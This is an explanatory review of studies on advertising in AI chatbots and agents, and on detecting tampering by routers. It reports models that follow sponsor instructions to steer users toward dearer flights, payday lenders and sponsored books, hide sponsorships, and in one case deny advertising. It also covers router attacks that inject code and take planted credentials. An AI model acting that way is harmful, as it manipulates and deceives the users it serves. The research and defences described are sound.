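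As the number of advertisements rose from one to five, every measure of user satisfaction fell at each step. The click score rose at first, then dipped slightly as the answers became less relevant.

The better answers also take longer to start. On the chatbot questions, the rewriting method generated about 850 tokens before the user saw the first word, compared with about 460 for Ad-Chat. At 100 tokens a second, the wait would be 8.5 seconds instead of 4.6.

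Hu and colleagues also asked 118 people to rate 40 of the answers. The raters preferred the rewriting method to Ad-Chat on nearly every measure, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.73. This agreement is reassuring, but model judges have known weaknesses. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 human judgments on where an advertisement should go in an otherwise unchanged answer, then asked eight leading models to make the same comparisons. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions appeared in the opposite order. GEM-Bench's judge avoids this error because it scored answers individually. But Ai and colleagues also found that the models' preferences differed systematically from people's, which could affect individual scores too.

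The scores in the table compare ways of advertising only with each other, not with an ad-free answer, so they don't show what users lose to advertising. *Ads that Talk Back* reports that telling a model to serve advertisements lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks by roughly 2%. Such benchmarks probably understate the harm, because sponsors have little reason to influence the answers to most benchmark questions.

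### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what 23 models from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. They defined seven kinds of conflict, based on advertising law and the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, such as being truthful, relevant and sufficiently informative.

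In the main test, each model worked as a booking assistant for a travel site. Its system prompt encouraged but didn't require it to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The user asked for help choosing between two similar flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In other tests, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline, or the sponsor was in another field. The table shows results for three of the models. Ranges cover different kinds of user and, in some tests, responses with and without reasoning first.

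| Behaviour | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | 83% | 50% | 28% |
| Described the sponsored flight more favourably* | 93–97% | 18–51% | 0–4% |
| Left out a price* | 0% | 0–9% | 0% |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship* | 35–38% | 81–99% | 95–100% |
| Solved a maths problem, then promoted a study service | 47% | 0% | 25% |
| Suggested a sponsored payday lender to someone in financial trouble | 60% or more | 60% or more | 0–1% |

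*Share of the answers that brought up the sponsored flight after the user had chosen another airline.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights' prices, durations or stopovers. The harm came from what the models recommended, emphasised and left out. Across the models, answers that mentioned the sponsored flight left out a price 21% of the time and did not say the flight was sponsored 65% of the time.

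A model's rank depends heavily on which behaviour a tester measures. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the three to recommend the more expensive flight and almost never suggested the payday lender, whose loans can trap borrowers in debt. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok disclosed the sponsorship more than half the time but nearly always made the sponsored flight sound better.

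These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The tests also relied on instructions in a prompt, which a router can easily add, so the results don't show what would happen if a company trained a model to favour a sponsor.

### Wealth, reasoning and commission

The models treated users differently depending on how rich they seemed. Wu and colleagues included details in the request, such as the user's occupation. On average, models recommended the more expensive flight to 64% of apparently well-off users and 49% of apparently disadvantaged ones.

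Reasoning before answering widened this gap. It raised the rate for well-off users by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The rate for disadvantaged users fell by an average of 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so this change could be due to chance.

To separate the effects of the user's wealth and the site's commission, Wu and colleagues gave the models both figures and fitted this formula:

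chance of recommending the sponsored flight = σ(α + β × (cₙ − cₛ) ÷ w + γ × r × cₛ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The prices of the unsponsored and sponsored flights are cₙ and cₛ, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. For each model, α is its starting tendency, while β and γ measure how much it responds to the user's cost and the site's income.

Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,300. The extra $700 is 140% of the wealth of someone with $500, but only 0.35% of the wealth of someone with $200,000. A model that takes the user's cost into account will therefore recommend the more expensive flight more readily to the richer person. Most models responded to the user's cost, but they responded less consistently to commission.

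Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo and got a clear result:

| Commission | User with $500 | User with $5,000 | User with $50,000 | User with $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Raising the commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference, but the user's wealth made a very large one. The more expensive flight was no better, so rich users got nothing for the extra money, even if they could more easily afford it.

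The models in Wu and colleagues' study recommended the more expensive sponsored flight 21% of the time on average even when the user could afford only the cheaper one. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

### A replication and a simple defence

Maier and colleagues also ran the flight test on ten open-weight models, most of them small. On average, these models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time, which supports the original finding. But the exact figure depends on which model judges the replies. The 47% comes from GPT-4o, the same judge Wu and colleagues used. On the same replies, the rate was 71% with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 65% with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

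Small technical mistakes can matter even more. In the first attempt at the replication, the judge used up its token allowance on reasoning before giving a verdict, and the software counted those replies as unclear, so the measured rate was only 4.7%. A router or an advertiser that reported a low rate of sponsored recommendations would therefore need to publish its code and the answers along with the percentage.

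Maier and colleagues then tried adding short requests to the user's message:

| Request added by the user | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

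The table request worked best, and it also reduced the rate from 53% to zero on the study's two OpenAI models. Part of the effect came from the instruction to pick the cheapest flight, which worked almost as well without a table. A user who cares about quality as well as price can't give such a simple rule.

Whether the defence works also depends on how the sponsor gets into the answer. The defence can override an instruction in the prompt when the model has details of the rival products, but it can't help if the router has removed the rivals from the search results or rewrites the answer after the model has finished.

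The payday loans are a harder problem because a person who urgently needs money may not be able to shop around. The two OpenAI models mentioned payday loans or lenders in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted these answers by searching for names and phrases, so the totals include a few warnings against the lenders. A manual check suggested that such warnings made up less than 2%.

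### Shopping agents as readers of advertisements

An AI agent may also read advertisements while it shops for someone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, then asked three models to choose a product.

A "Sponsored" label made a product less likely to be chosen when everything else stayed the same. An "Overall Pick" label, which looks like the shop's own recommendation, had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the results were:

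| Agent's model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

An advertiser usually pays for a better position as well as the label, and position matters more. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. According to the researchers' formula, moving that product to second place in the top row would raise its chance to about 27%, or to about 24% if it were also labelled "Sponsored".

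These effects persisted when the agents read a plain list of product data, which is closer than a web page to what a router handles. Telling the models to ignore position didn't help much. The results also give a shop or router a reason to present paid placements as endorsements, because agents partly discount advertising but trust recommendations.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on complete purchases. They built nine simulated marketplaces and 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one product that best met the user's request. They then added eight common sales tactics, including sponsored placement, costs that appear late and claims that stock is running out. The products and their true prices stayed the same. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without the tactics and 17.3% with them.

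Sponsored placement did more damage than any other single tactic. In the general shop, it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 100% to 63% when the model used little reasoning. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the page. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 trials but never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The position therefore affected both whether agents found the product and how they judged it.

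More reasoning helped here, unlike in the flight test with well-off users. With all eight tactics in use, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. One likely explanation is that these users had stated exactly what they wanted, so the agent could check its choice against the request. The travel assistant also had instructions from the site, and more reasoning gave it more chances to justify following them.

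Reasoning didn't help when the agent stopped looking too early. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort found the best product 90% of the time without the tactics, but in none of the 50 trials with them. Each time, it bought an acceptable product from the first page. When Li and colleagues made it write down the user's goal before browsing and verify its choice before buying, its success rate rose to 80%. A router that supplies search results has similar control over what an agent sees first, but an agent that followed this procedure would be harder to steer.

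### Influence beyond the named product

Most of these experiments concern a product that the answer names or the agent buys. Qiu and Mei argue that payment can influence users in less visible ways, and they divide commercial influence into four tiers. Applied to the database question, they might look like this:

| Tier | What the sponsor promotes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | A particular product | The answer recommends Acmebase |
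| Content framing | A category or a point of view | The answer dwells on how hard it is to run your own database |
| Behavioural redirection | The user's next step | The assistant offers to open a comparison site that favours Acmebase |
| Preference shaping | A lasting habit or belief | Over months, the assistant treats paid hosting as the normal choice |

An answer's framing can lead readers to choose a product that the answer never mentions. Suppose 20% of organic answers focus on hosted databases. Programmers choose Acmebase 30% of the time after reading one of these answers and 2% of the time after reading any other. Acmebase's share is then 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%. If a sponsor pays to make 70% of the answers focus on hosted databases, the share rises to 21.6%. A tester who counted mentions of Acmebase might find no change.

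According to Qiu and Mei, such influence would be trustworthy only if it were ethically acceptable and users or auditors could detect it, measure it against an answer without it, and discount or refuse it. These conditions are harder to meet at each tier. A tester can find a product's name in one answer, but to find a change in users' preferences, the tester would have to follow them for months and then rule out other possible causes.

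Qiu and Mei report that, as of May 2026, the major AI products that carried advertising kept it visibly separate from the answer. They consider the less visible tiers the greater threat to people's autonomy, but the evidence for this is still thin, as they partly acknowledge. Studies have shown that conversations with AI can change people's political views and beliefs, but there is little direct evidence of a company using a chatbot to make money by changing its customers' long-term preferences.

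### Whether a relevant advertisement can improve an answer

Defenders of advertising in AI answers argue that a relevant advertisement can be useful. Qiu and Mei agree in principle, because people have limited time and may benefit from learning about a product that suits them.

Suppose Acmebase introduced a free plan last week, after the model's training had ended. A programmer who doesn't want to maintain a database would be glad to hear about it. The advertisement would improve the answer by adding a true and useful fact that wasn't in the training data, provided that it doesn't replace a better option.

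But the programmer benefits from the fact itself, which the model could use without any payment. A tester could separate the effect of the information from that of the instruction by adding a third version of the prompt, which contains Acmebase's product details but no instruction to favour it. If the model recommends Acmebase in 2 of 100 organic answers, 30 of 100 with the details and 60 of 100 with both, then the details account for 28 percentage points of the increase and the instruction for the other 30.

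In the flight tests, the model already had the details of both flights, so the sponsorship added no useful information. Wu and colleagues also made the sponsored flight more expensive in every test, and *CAVEAT* never promoted the best product. These experiments measure what happens when the sponsor's interests conflict with the user's, but they can't show how often such conflicts occur with real advertisers.

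In 16 of the 40 cases in Li's headphone study, the sponsored product was the best choice. The program recommended it in all 16 after the slanted question, so the user lost nothing. But the slanted question didn't improve the outcome in any of the 40 cases.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a fifth of the books had been randomly designated as sponsored. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61% chose one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search page that ranked the sponsored books highly. Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups.

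The steering didn't measurably reduce what people thought their book was worth, which is some comfort for advertisers. But many novels may suit the same reader about equally well, so the result may not apply to a choice between two similar flights at very different prices. The study also doesn't show that sponsorship improved the advice. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but no more confident that the book was right for them.

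Relevance also does little to protect users from higher prices. Suppose Acmebase and Betabase offer equally good databases at $25 and $15 a month, and both cost $10 to run. Acmebase makes three times as much profit per customer, so it can bid more for the recommendation. Both products are relevant, and an auction based on bids and relevance would choose the more expensive one.

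## Whether people notice a sponsored answer

A person who knows that somebody paid for a recommendation can trust it less or look elsewhere. In experiments with sponsored chatbots, most people didn't realise the answers were sponsored, and ordinary labels helped only some of them notice.

### The Michigan experiment

*Ads that Talk Back*, by Brian Jay Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues at the University of Michigan, first appeared in September 2024, and a journal published it in December 2025. The researchers asked 179 people in the United States to use a chatbot for about 11 minutes, for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter, and then answer questions about it. They told the participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality.

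One group saw no advertisements, and another saw products worked into the answers without a label. A third saw the same kind of advertising, with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each answer that contained it. Half of each group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and half used the older GPT-3.5, so each combination of group and model had only 28 to 31 people.

Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertising noticed products or brands, depending on the combination, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references. About half of the 58 people who had the label said they hadn't noticed it, and *Ads that Talk Back* reports that at most four clicked it.

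Participants rated the chatbot before the researchers mentioned advertising. GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements got the highest scores for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, above GPT-4o with no advertisements. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every part of the questionnaire. Each group had about 30 people, so some of these differences could be due to chance. GPT-3.5, which one participant called "more of a salesperson," advertised more clumsily than GPT-4o.

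*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that many participants said the chatbot had affected their decisions, and that some had "outsourced" decisions to it completely. Most of the examples in the full study concern ordinary advice, such as a meal plan or baking tips, but one person said a sponsored link had given them the idea of using a travel website. The experiment didn't measure purchases, and only seven people clicked any link in an answer.

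The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, about eight times per conversation. A commercial service that advertised less often might annoy people less and be harder to catch.

### Sponsored books with and without a label

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues recorded which books people chose, with about 400 people in each group. It used five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

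| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

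The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero.

The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower in the group that saw the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half of the people who had read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books chose one of them.

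The chatbots' writing may explain why. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and 64 more when labels were present. They also added caveats to the unsponsored books, and this was the technique most closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book, among those the researchers counted. Readers can't tell from a label beside one book why another got a lukewarm description. In some labelled conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

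The books cost no more than $10 and participants weren't spending their own money, so they had little reason to be careful. People might check a more expensive recommendation more thoroughly.

### Knowing about a conflict of interest

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a choice with a right answer. Participants set up a savings plan and chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. The providers differed only in their fees, so one of them always left the investor with more money. An investor who pays in an amount x each period ends up with a sum proportional to

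(x − β) × (1 − α)

where β is the commission on each purchase and α is the fee on the final value. Suppose one provider charges $1 and 4%, and the other charges $4 and 1%. For payments of $50, the formula gives 47.04 for the first and 45.54 for the second. Above $100 the second provider is better. Few people would see this at a glance.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people who chose the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it was instructed to promote that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it was instructed to promote the worse one. In another version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's bank, and its influence was about the same even though participants learned that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. The bank's chatbot lowered the share who chose the better provider by 13.6 points more than did human advisers who had no financial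 training and earned a commission for the same result.

A more specific disclosure worked better in an experiment on political opinions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The conversation moved people's support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label modelled on the European Union's design. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but nearly everyone without it had also known they were talking to an AI.

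A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. The shift fell to 6.3 points. This group also found the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most, and the effect may fade once people have seen many such notices.

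The difference between the two experiments may come from what people could do with the warning. Someone who distrusts a political argument can keep the opinion they already had. An investor who can't compare the fees has no other basis for choosing, and neither does a programmer who has never used either of the databases in an answer.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In most of these experiments, people used a persuasive chatbot for a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who spent weeks using a general-purpose assistant built for the study. With some of them, the assistant covertly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

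After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers usually differ.) A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never raised it with four in ten people. Even among people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

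This is a good reason not to treat the 61% from the e-book experiment as a forecast for everyday use. But an advertiser has an easier job than a political campaign. A programmer who asks which database to use has already raised the subject, and Acmebase needs only one decision, not a lasting change of mind. The effect was also larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, although this comparison wasn't randomised.

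People who used the modified assistant sensed some of the persuasion. They rated it slightly more biased than users of the unmodified assistant rated theirs, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were 0.11 standard deviations less inclined to keep using it. They didn't measurably use it less during the study, but Velez and colleagues were paying them to use it.

### What a good label costs the seller

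A label protects readers by making them less likely to follow a paid recommendation, which also makes the recommendation worth less to the advertiser. The database company, for example, could afford 6 cents per relevant request to influence a recommendation. If a disclosure halved that influence, as showing the instructions did in the political experiment, the company could afford only 3 cents, and the seller of the placement would lose up to $30,000 on a million relevant requests. The seller would lose much less if half of readers overlooked the label.

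The Michigan results support the same conclusion. In *Ads that Talk Back*, people received products about 19% more positively when GPT-4o promoted them without a label than in any other condition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who saw it rated the AI's good intentions 3.5 on average, compared with 5.0 among people who didn't, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations. They still trusted its advice less than the other group did after the researchers told both groups about the AI's true incentive. Companies that earn money from persuasion have little reason to add such an interface.

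Sellers can make a fair argument against heavy labelling, though. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment, *When AI advertises* (Qin, Lin and Zhang, 2026), in which an advertising disclosure on a product users had explicitly asked for lowered their trust in the AI, because the AI seemed less neutral. If that product is the best one for them, the label may put them off good advice. The chatbot that promoted the better fund did help investors, and a disclosure strong enough to make them ignore it would have removed that benefit. Wu and Bao add that a very prominent label can interrupt a conversation and make it less satisfying.

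The share of sponsored choices fell by 20.5 percentage points with the e-book chatbots that tried to avoid notice, compared with 5.7 points with the labeled chatbots. On those figures, an advertiser would sell more with an open label than with subtle persuasion. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book also fell, by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot but only 1.2 points in the group with the search page.

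A company that runs its own chatbot has to weigh those losses against its advertising income. Ji and colleagues cite a survey by the research company Zappi in which 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. A router has less to lose, because an angry user will probably blame the application whose name is on the screen. The router loses business only if the application's developer notices and moves to a competitor.

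### A label on a card and a label on a phrase

When an advertisement has its own card, a single label covers everything in it. The reader can see where the advertisement starts and ends, and can skip it.

A label inside a paragraph is harder to interpret. Suppose an answer reads: "Acmebase (sponsored) backs up your data every night. Running PostgreSQL yourself takes regular maintenance." The label clearly applies to the name, but the reader can't tell whether somebody also paid for the second sentence. The e-book experiment suggests that the second sentence may be more persuasive than the first. In the Michigan experiment, the label appeared below the whole answer, so even people who noticed it had to click to see which products it referred to.

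Users also copy answers into other documents, and an ad written into the text is copied too, while an ad on a separate card is not. While helping one participant with a cover letter, the Michigan chatbot wrote that the applicant enjoyed making classroom materials on "platforms like Canva," a design service. An employer reading that letter would see no label, and the applicant could hardly leave the word "sponsored" in it.

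None of these experiments tested the same advertisement in both forms. The closest evidence comes from the e-book chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Its users chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, far less often than users of the persuasive chatbots. A card beside an unchanged answer would probably have a similarly weak influence, so advertisers would pay less for it. A card also doesn't protect users if the sponsor has influenced the answer next to it.

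### Labels lost between router and reader

In both the Michigan experiment and the one on political opinions, the researchers controlled what participants saw on screen. The Michigan website displayed the "Sponsored" link itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr put their disclosures on the survey page, and the server that ran the chatbot had no information about which disclosure a person had seen. A router, by contrast, controls the text it sends but not what the application displays.

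An application can drop a label by accident. If the router sends the label as a separate field, an application that displays only the text will ignore it. If the label is part of the text, it may be lost when the developer's software shortens the answer, has a second model summarise it, or extracts a single product name. An application that reads answers aloud may leave out a label that is only a small symbol or a change of colour.

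The developer may also remove the label on purpose to protect users' opinion of the application. In the Michigan experiment, people who saw labels thought less of the chatbot. If the discount on tokens depends only on delivering the sponsored text, the developer can remove the label and still get the discount.

A router could require developers by contract to display the label and could periodically test their applications. But an answer may pass through a second router before it reaches the application, and the first router may have no contract with the application's developer. Users may also miss a displayed label. If 80% of applications showed it and half of their users noticed it, as in Michigan, it would reach 40% of users.

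Some users will ask the chatbot about advertising. About 18 people in the Michigan experiment did so, far more than clicked the label. One complained that the chatbot "LIED to me" by denying that anyone was paying it to advertise. A model behind a router could mistakenly give the same answer, because it has no information about an advertisement that the router will add after it finishes writing.

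A separate card is safer in this respect because it contains both the label and the advertisement. If an application drops the card, the advertiser loses a showing but the user isn't misled. If an application removes the word "sponsored" from a paragraph, the recommendation of Acmebase stays in the answer and looks like the model's own advice.

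## How a customer could check that a response was not altered

Routing services would not be the first companies to sell advertising in content they deliver. In the 2000s, some internet providers inserted advertisements into web pages as they delivered them to customers. Browser extensions later did the same to many more people.

### Advertisements inserted into web pages

*Detecting In-Flight Page Changes with Web Tripwires* (Reis, Gribble and colleagues, 2008) measured how often web pages changed between the server and the browser. The test page contained a "web tripwire," a short program that compared the page the browser received with the one the server sent. Over 20 days in the summer of 2007, visitors from 50,171 internet addresses loaded the page, and 657 of those addresses (1.3%) received an altered version. Popup blockers and similar software on the visitors' own computers caused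 about 70% of the changes. Sixteen addresses received injected advertisements. Six of these were on the network of MetroFi, which offered free wireless access and added advertisements to every page.

These figures are only a rough guide, because most visitors came from technology news sites, and a company that wanted to avoid detection could have left the test page unaltered or removed the tripwire.

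Websites have since moved to encrypted connections, which prevent an internet provider from reading or changing a page in transit. But Reis and colleagues pointed out that a proxy at one end of the encrypted connection can still alter the page without the website detecting the change.

A browser extension has a similar advantage because it works on the page after the browser has decrypted it. In *Ad Injection at Scale*, Thomas, Bursztein and colleagues (2015) checked more than 100 million views of Google pages in 2014 and found injected advertising at 5.5% of the IP addresses that visited each day. They also identified 50,870 Chrome extensions that injected advertisements. Injection was only modestly less common on encrypted connections (4.5%) than on unencrypted ones (6.1%). The most common injector, Superfish, took in more than $35 million in 2013, and companies such as Walmart and Sears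 unknowingly paid for traffic from injectors.

A router is in the same position as the extension. The encrypted connections to the application and the provider both end at the router, so encryption protects the answer from everyone except the router.

### Two studies of routers

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers for malicious behavior. One paid router and eight free ones inserted harmful code into responses. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted account.

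The researchers bought the paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores, and collected the free ones from public communities. These sellers have little in common with a company like OpenRouter, which has a reputation and large customers to lose. Even for small sellers, the paid figure is imprecise, because with one case among 28, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 18%.

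Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, studied 20 more ordinary services. Most had public prices and an English interface, and accepted a credit card or PayPal. The researchers sent harmless requests for code and setup instructions, then screened 3,332 responses for suspicious software packages, commands and web addresses. They confirmed no injected content. If each response were an independent test, the true injection rate would probably be below 0.09%.

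Neither study was designed to detect paid recommendations. In the second, the reviewers classified any recommendation related to the task as harmless, so if a router had added a sponsored suggestion of Acmebase to an answer about databases, it would probably have passed. The studies therefore don't show whether routers already secretly sell such placements.

### Comparing answers with the provider's own

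A customer with an account at the model's maker can send the same questions to the maker and the router and compare the answers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and flagged a router if its share of correct answers differed clearly from the maker's.

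The test flagged seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This difference could still be due to chance. Through the worst router, "Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through the official service.

To find out how much substitution the test could miss, the researchers mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper models:

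| Genuine model | Cheaper model | Share of answers replaced | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 25% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 78% |

With no replacement, the test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulations for each model. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheap models. Real routers also change over time. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of router and model gained or lost a flag.

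A flag doesn't show whether the router used a cheaper model, added instructions or reduced the model's reasoning. The test also relies on knowledge questions, which don't involve products a sponsor would want to promote. A router could therefore leave those answers unaltered and pass the test while selling placements in every product recommendation.

A customer can test for sponsorship by asking about products. Suppose the model recommends Acmebase in 2% of unsponsored answers and 60% of sponsored ones, and the router sponsors one answer in five. Answers through the router will then recommend Acmebase 13.6% of the time. If the customer asks the same question 100 times through the router and 100 times directly, the difference will show up clearly more than 80% of the time, and the test will cost about $1.80 on Gemini 4 Argon. If the router sponsors only one answer in 50, the rate through the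 router is 3.2%. The customer would then need to ask about 2,900 times each way, which would cost about $53.

This check works only if the router treats the tester like everyone else. Of the 65 common ad-injection scripts that Thomas and colleagues identified, 31 hid from requests from Google's addresses. One of the malicious routers altered responses only after 50 earlier requests, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. A customer can make such evasion harder by mixing test questions into real traffic over several weeks.

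### Counting the tokens

An instruction added to the prompt makes it longer, so the bill can reveal the addition. For one question, OpenAI's own service counted 36 input tokens, while two of the routers in Wu, Zhao and colleagues' study reported 4,416. Five of the 20 routers reported at least 4,200 more tokens than the official service for identical requests. Either a hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain the surplus. One of the five let customers check their balance automatically, and it had charged for the extra tokens.

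A sponsor's instruction could be much shorter. ZeroClick's offers, for example, take 200 to 400 tokens each. In five of the study's other comparisons, the router's count ranged from 355 tokens below the official count to 734 above it, so a customer could miss a single offer among ordinary discrepancies.

The router also controls the token count it reports. It could leave a 300-token offer out of the count and pay the provider for those tokens itself. On Argon this would cost 0.06 cents, a small part of the 2.5 cents that one showing earns at a $25 CPM.

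### Testing whether the model is the stated one

Checking for correct answers uses only a little of the information in a response. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording as well. The tester collects many answers to the same prompts from the service under test and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates

distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

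where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from one matches an answer from the other at only 14 positions on average, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14), or 12. If both ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 20 and the distance close to zero. To judge whether 12 is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least 12.

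With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically caught 77% of cases in which somebody had compressed the model or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text). The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 5%. The test almost always detected when the whole model had been replaced, except between close relatives such as two versions of Meta's Llama.

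The researchers then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each test cost less than $1. The differences weren't necessarily dishonest, since a provider may make a mistake in its settings or compress a model to save money.

The test could also help detect a model retrained to favor a sponsor. In one experiment, the researchers retrained a Llama model on code, and the test detected the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Retraining a model to recommend Acmebase might therefore also change its answers on topics unrelated to databases. But if the router adds an instruction only when someone asks about databases, its other answers stay the same, and a test that uses Wikipedia articles would miss the change.

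Later work has applied the method to resellers of closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 from one reseller differed from the official version on two sets of difficult questions, but warns that passing the test doesn't guarantee faithful service. The test can also miss rewritten answers. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to one kind of altered response in *Rewriting the Response Path*, and it flagged only 54% of the runs.

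### Answers signed by the provider

These tests all look for statistical traces of tampering, but a digital signature could prove that a particular answer is unchanged. The provider uses a secret key to compute a short code, the signature, from the answer, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the router changes a word that the signature covers, the check fails, and the router can't make a new signature without the secret key. According to *Your Agent Is Mine*, as of April 2026 no provider enforced this kind of protection between the customer and the model.

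Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c. A small program on the customer's computer checks each signature before the coding agent acts on the response. In tests on a widely used open-source router, it rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than a millisecond for a five-second answer.

However, sign-c signs only the parts of a response that tell an agent what to do, such as a command to install a library, and not ordinary prose. The check would detect if the router changed that command so that the agent installed Acmebase's library instead, but not if the router added a sentence praising Acmebase.

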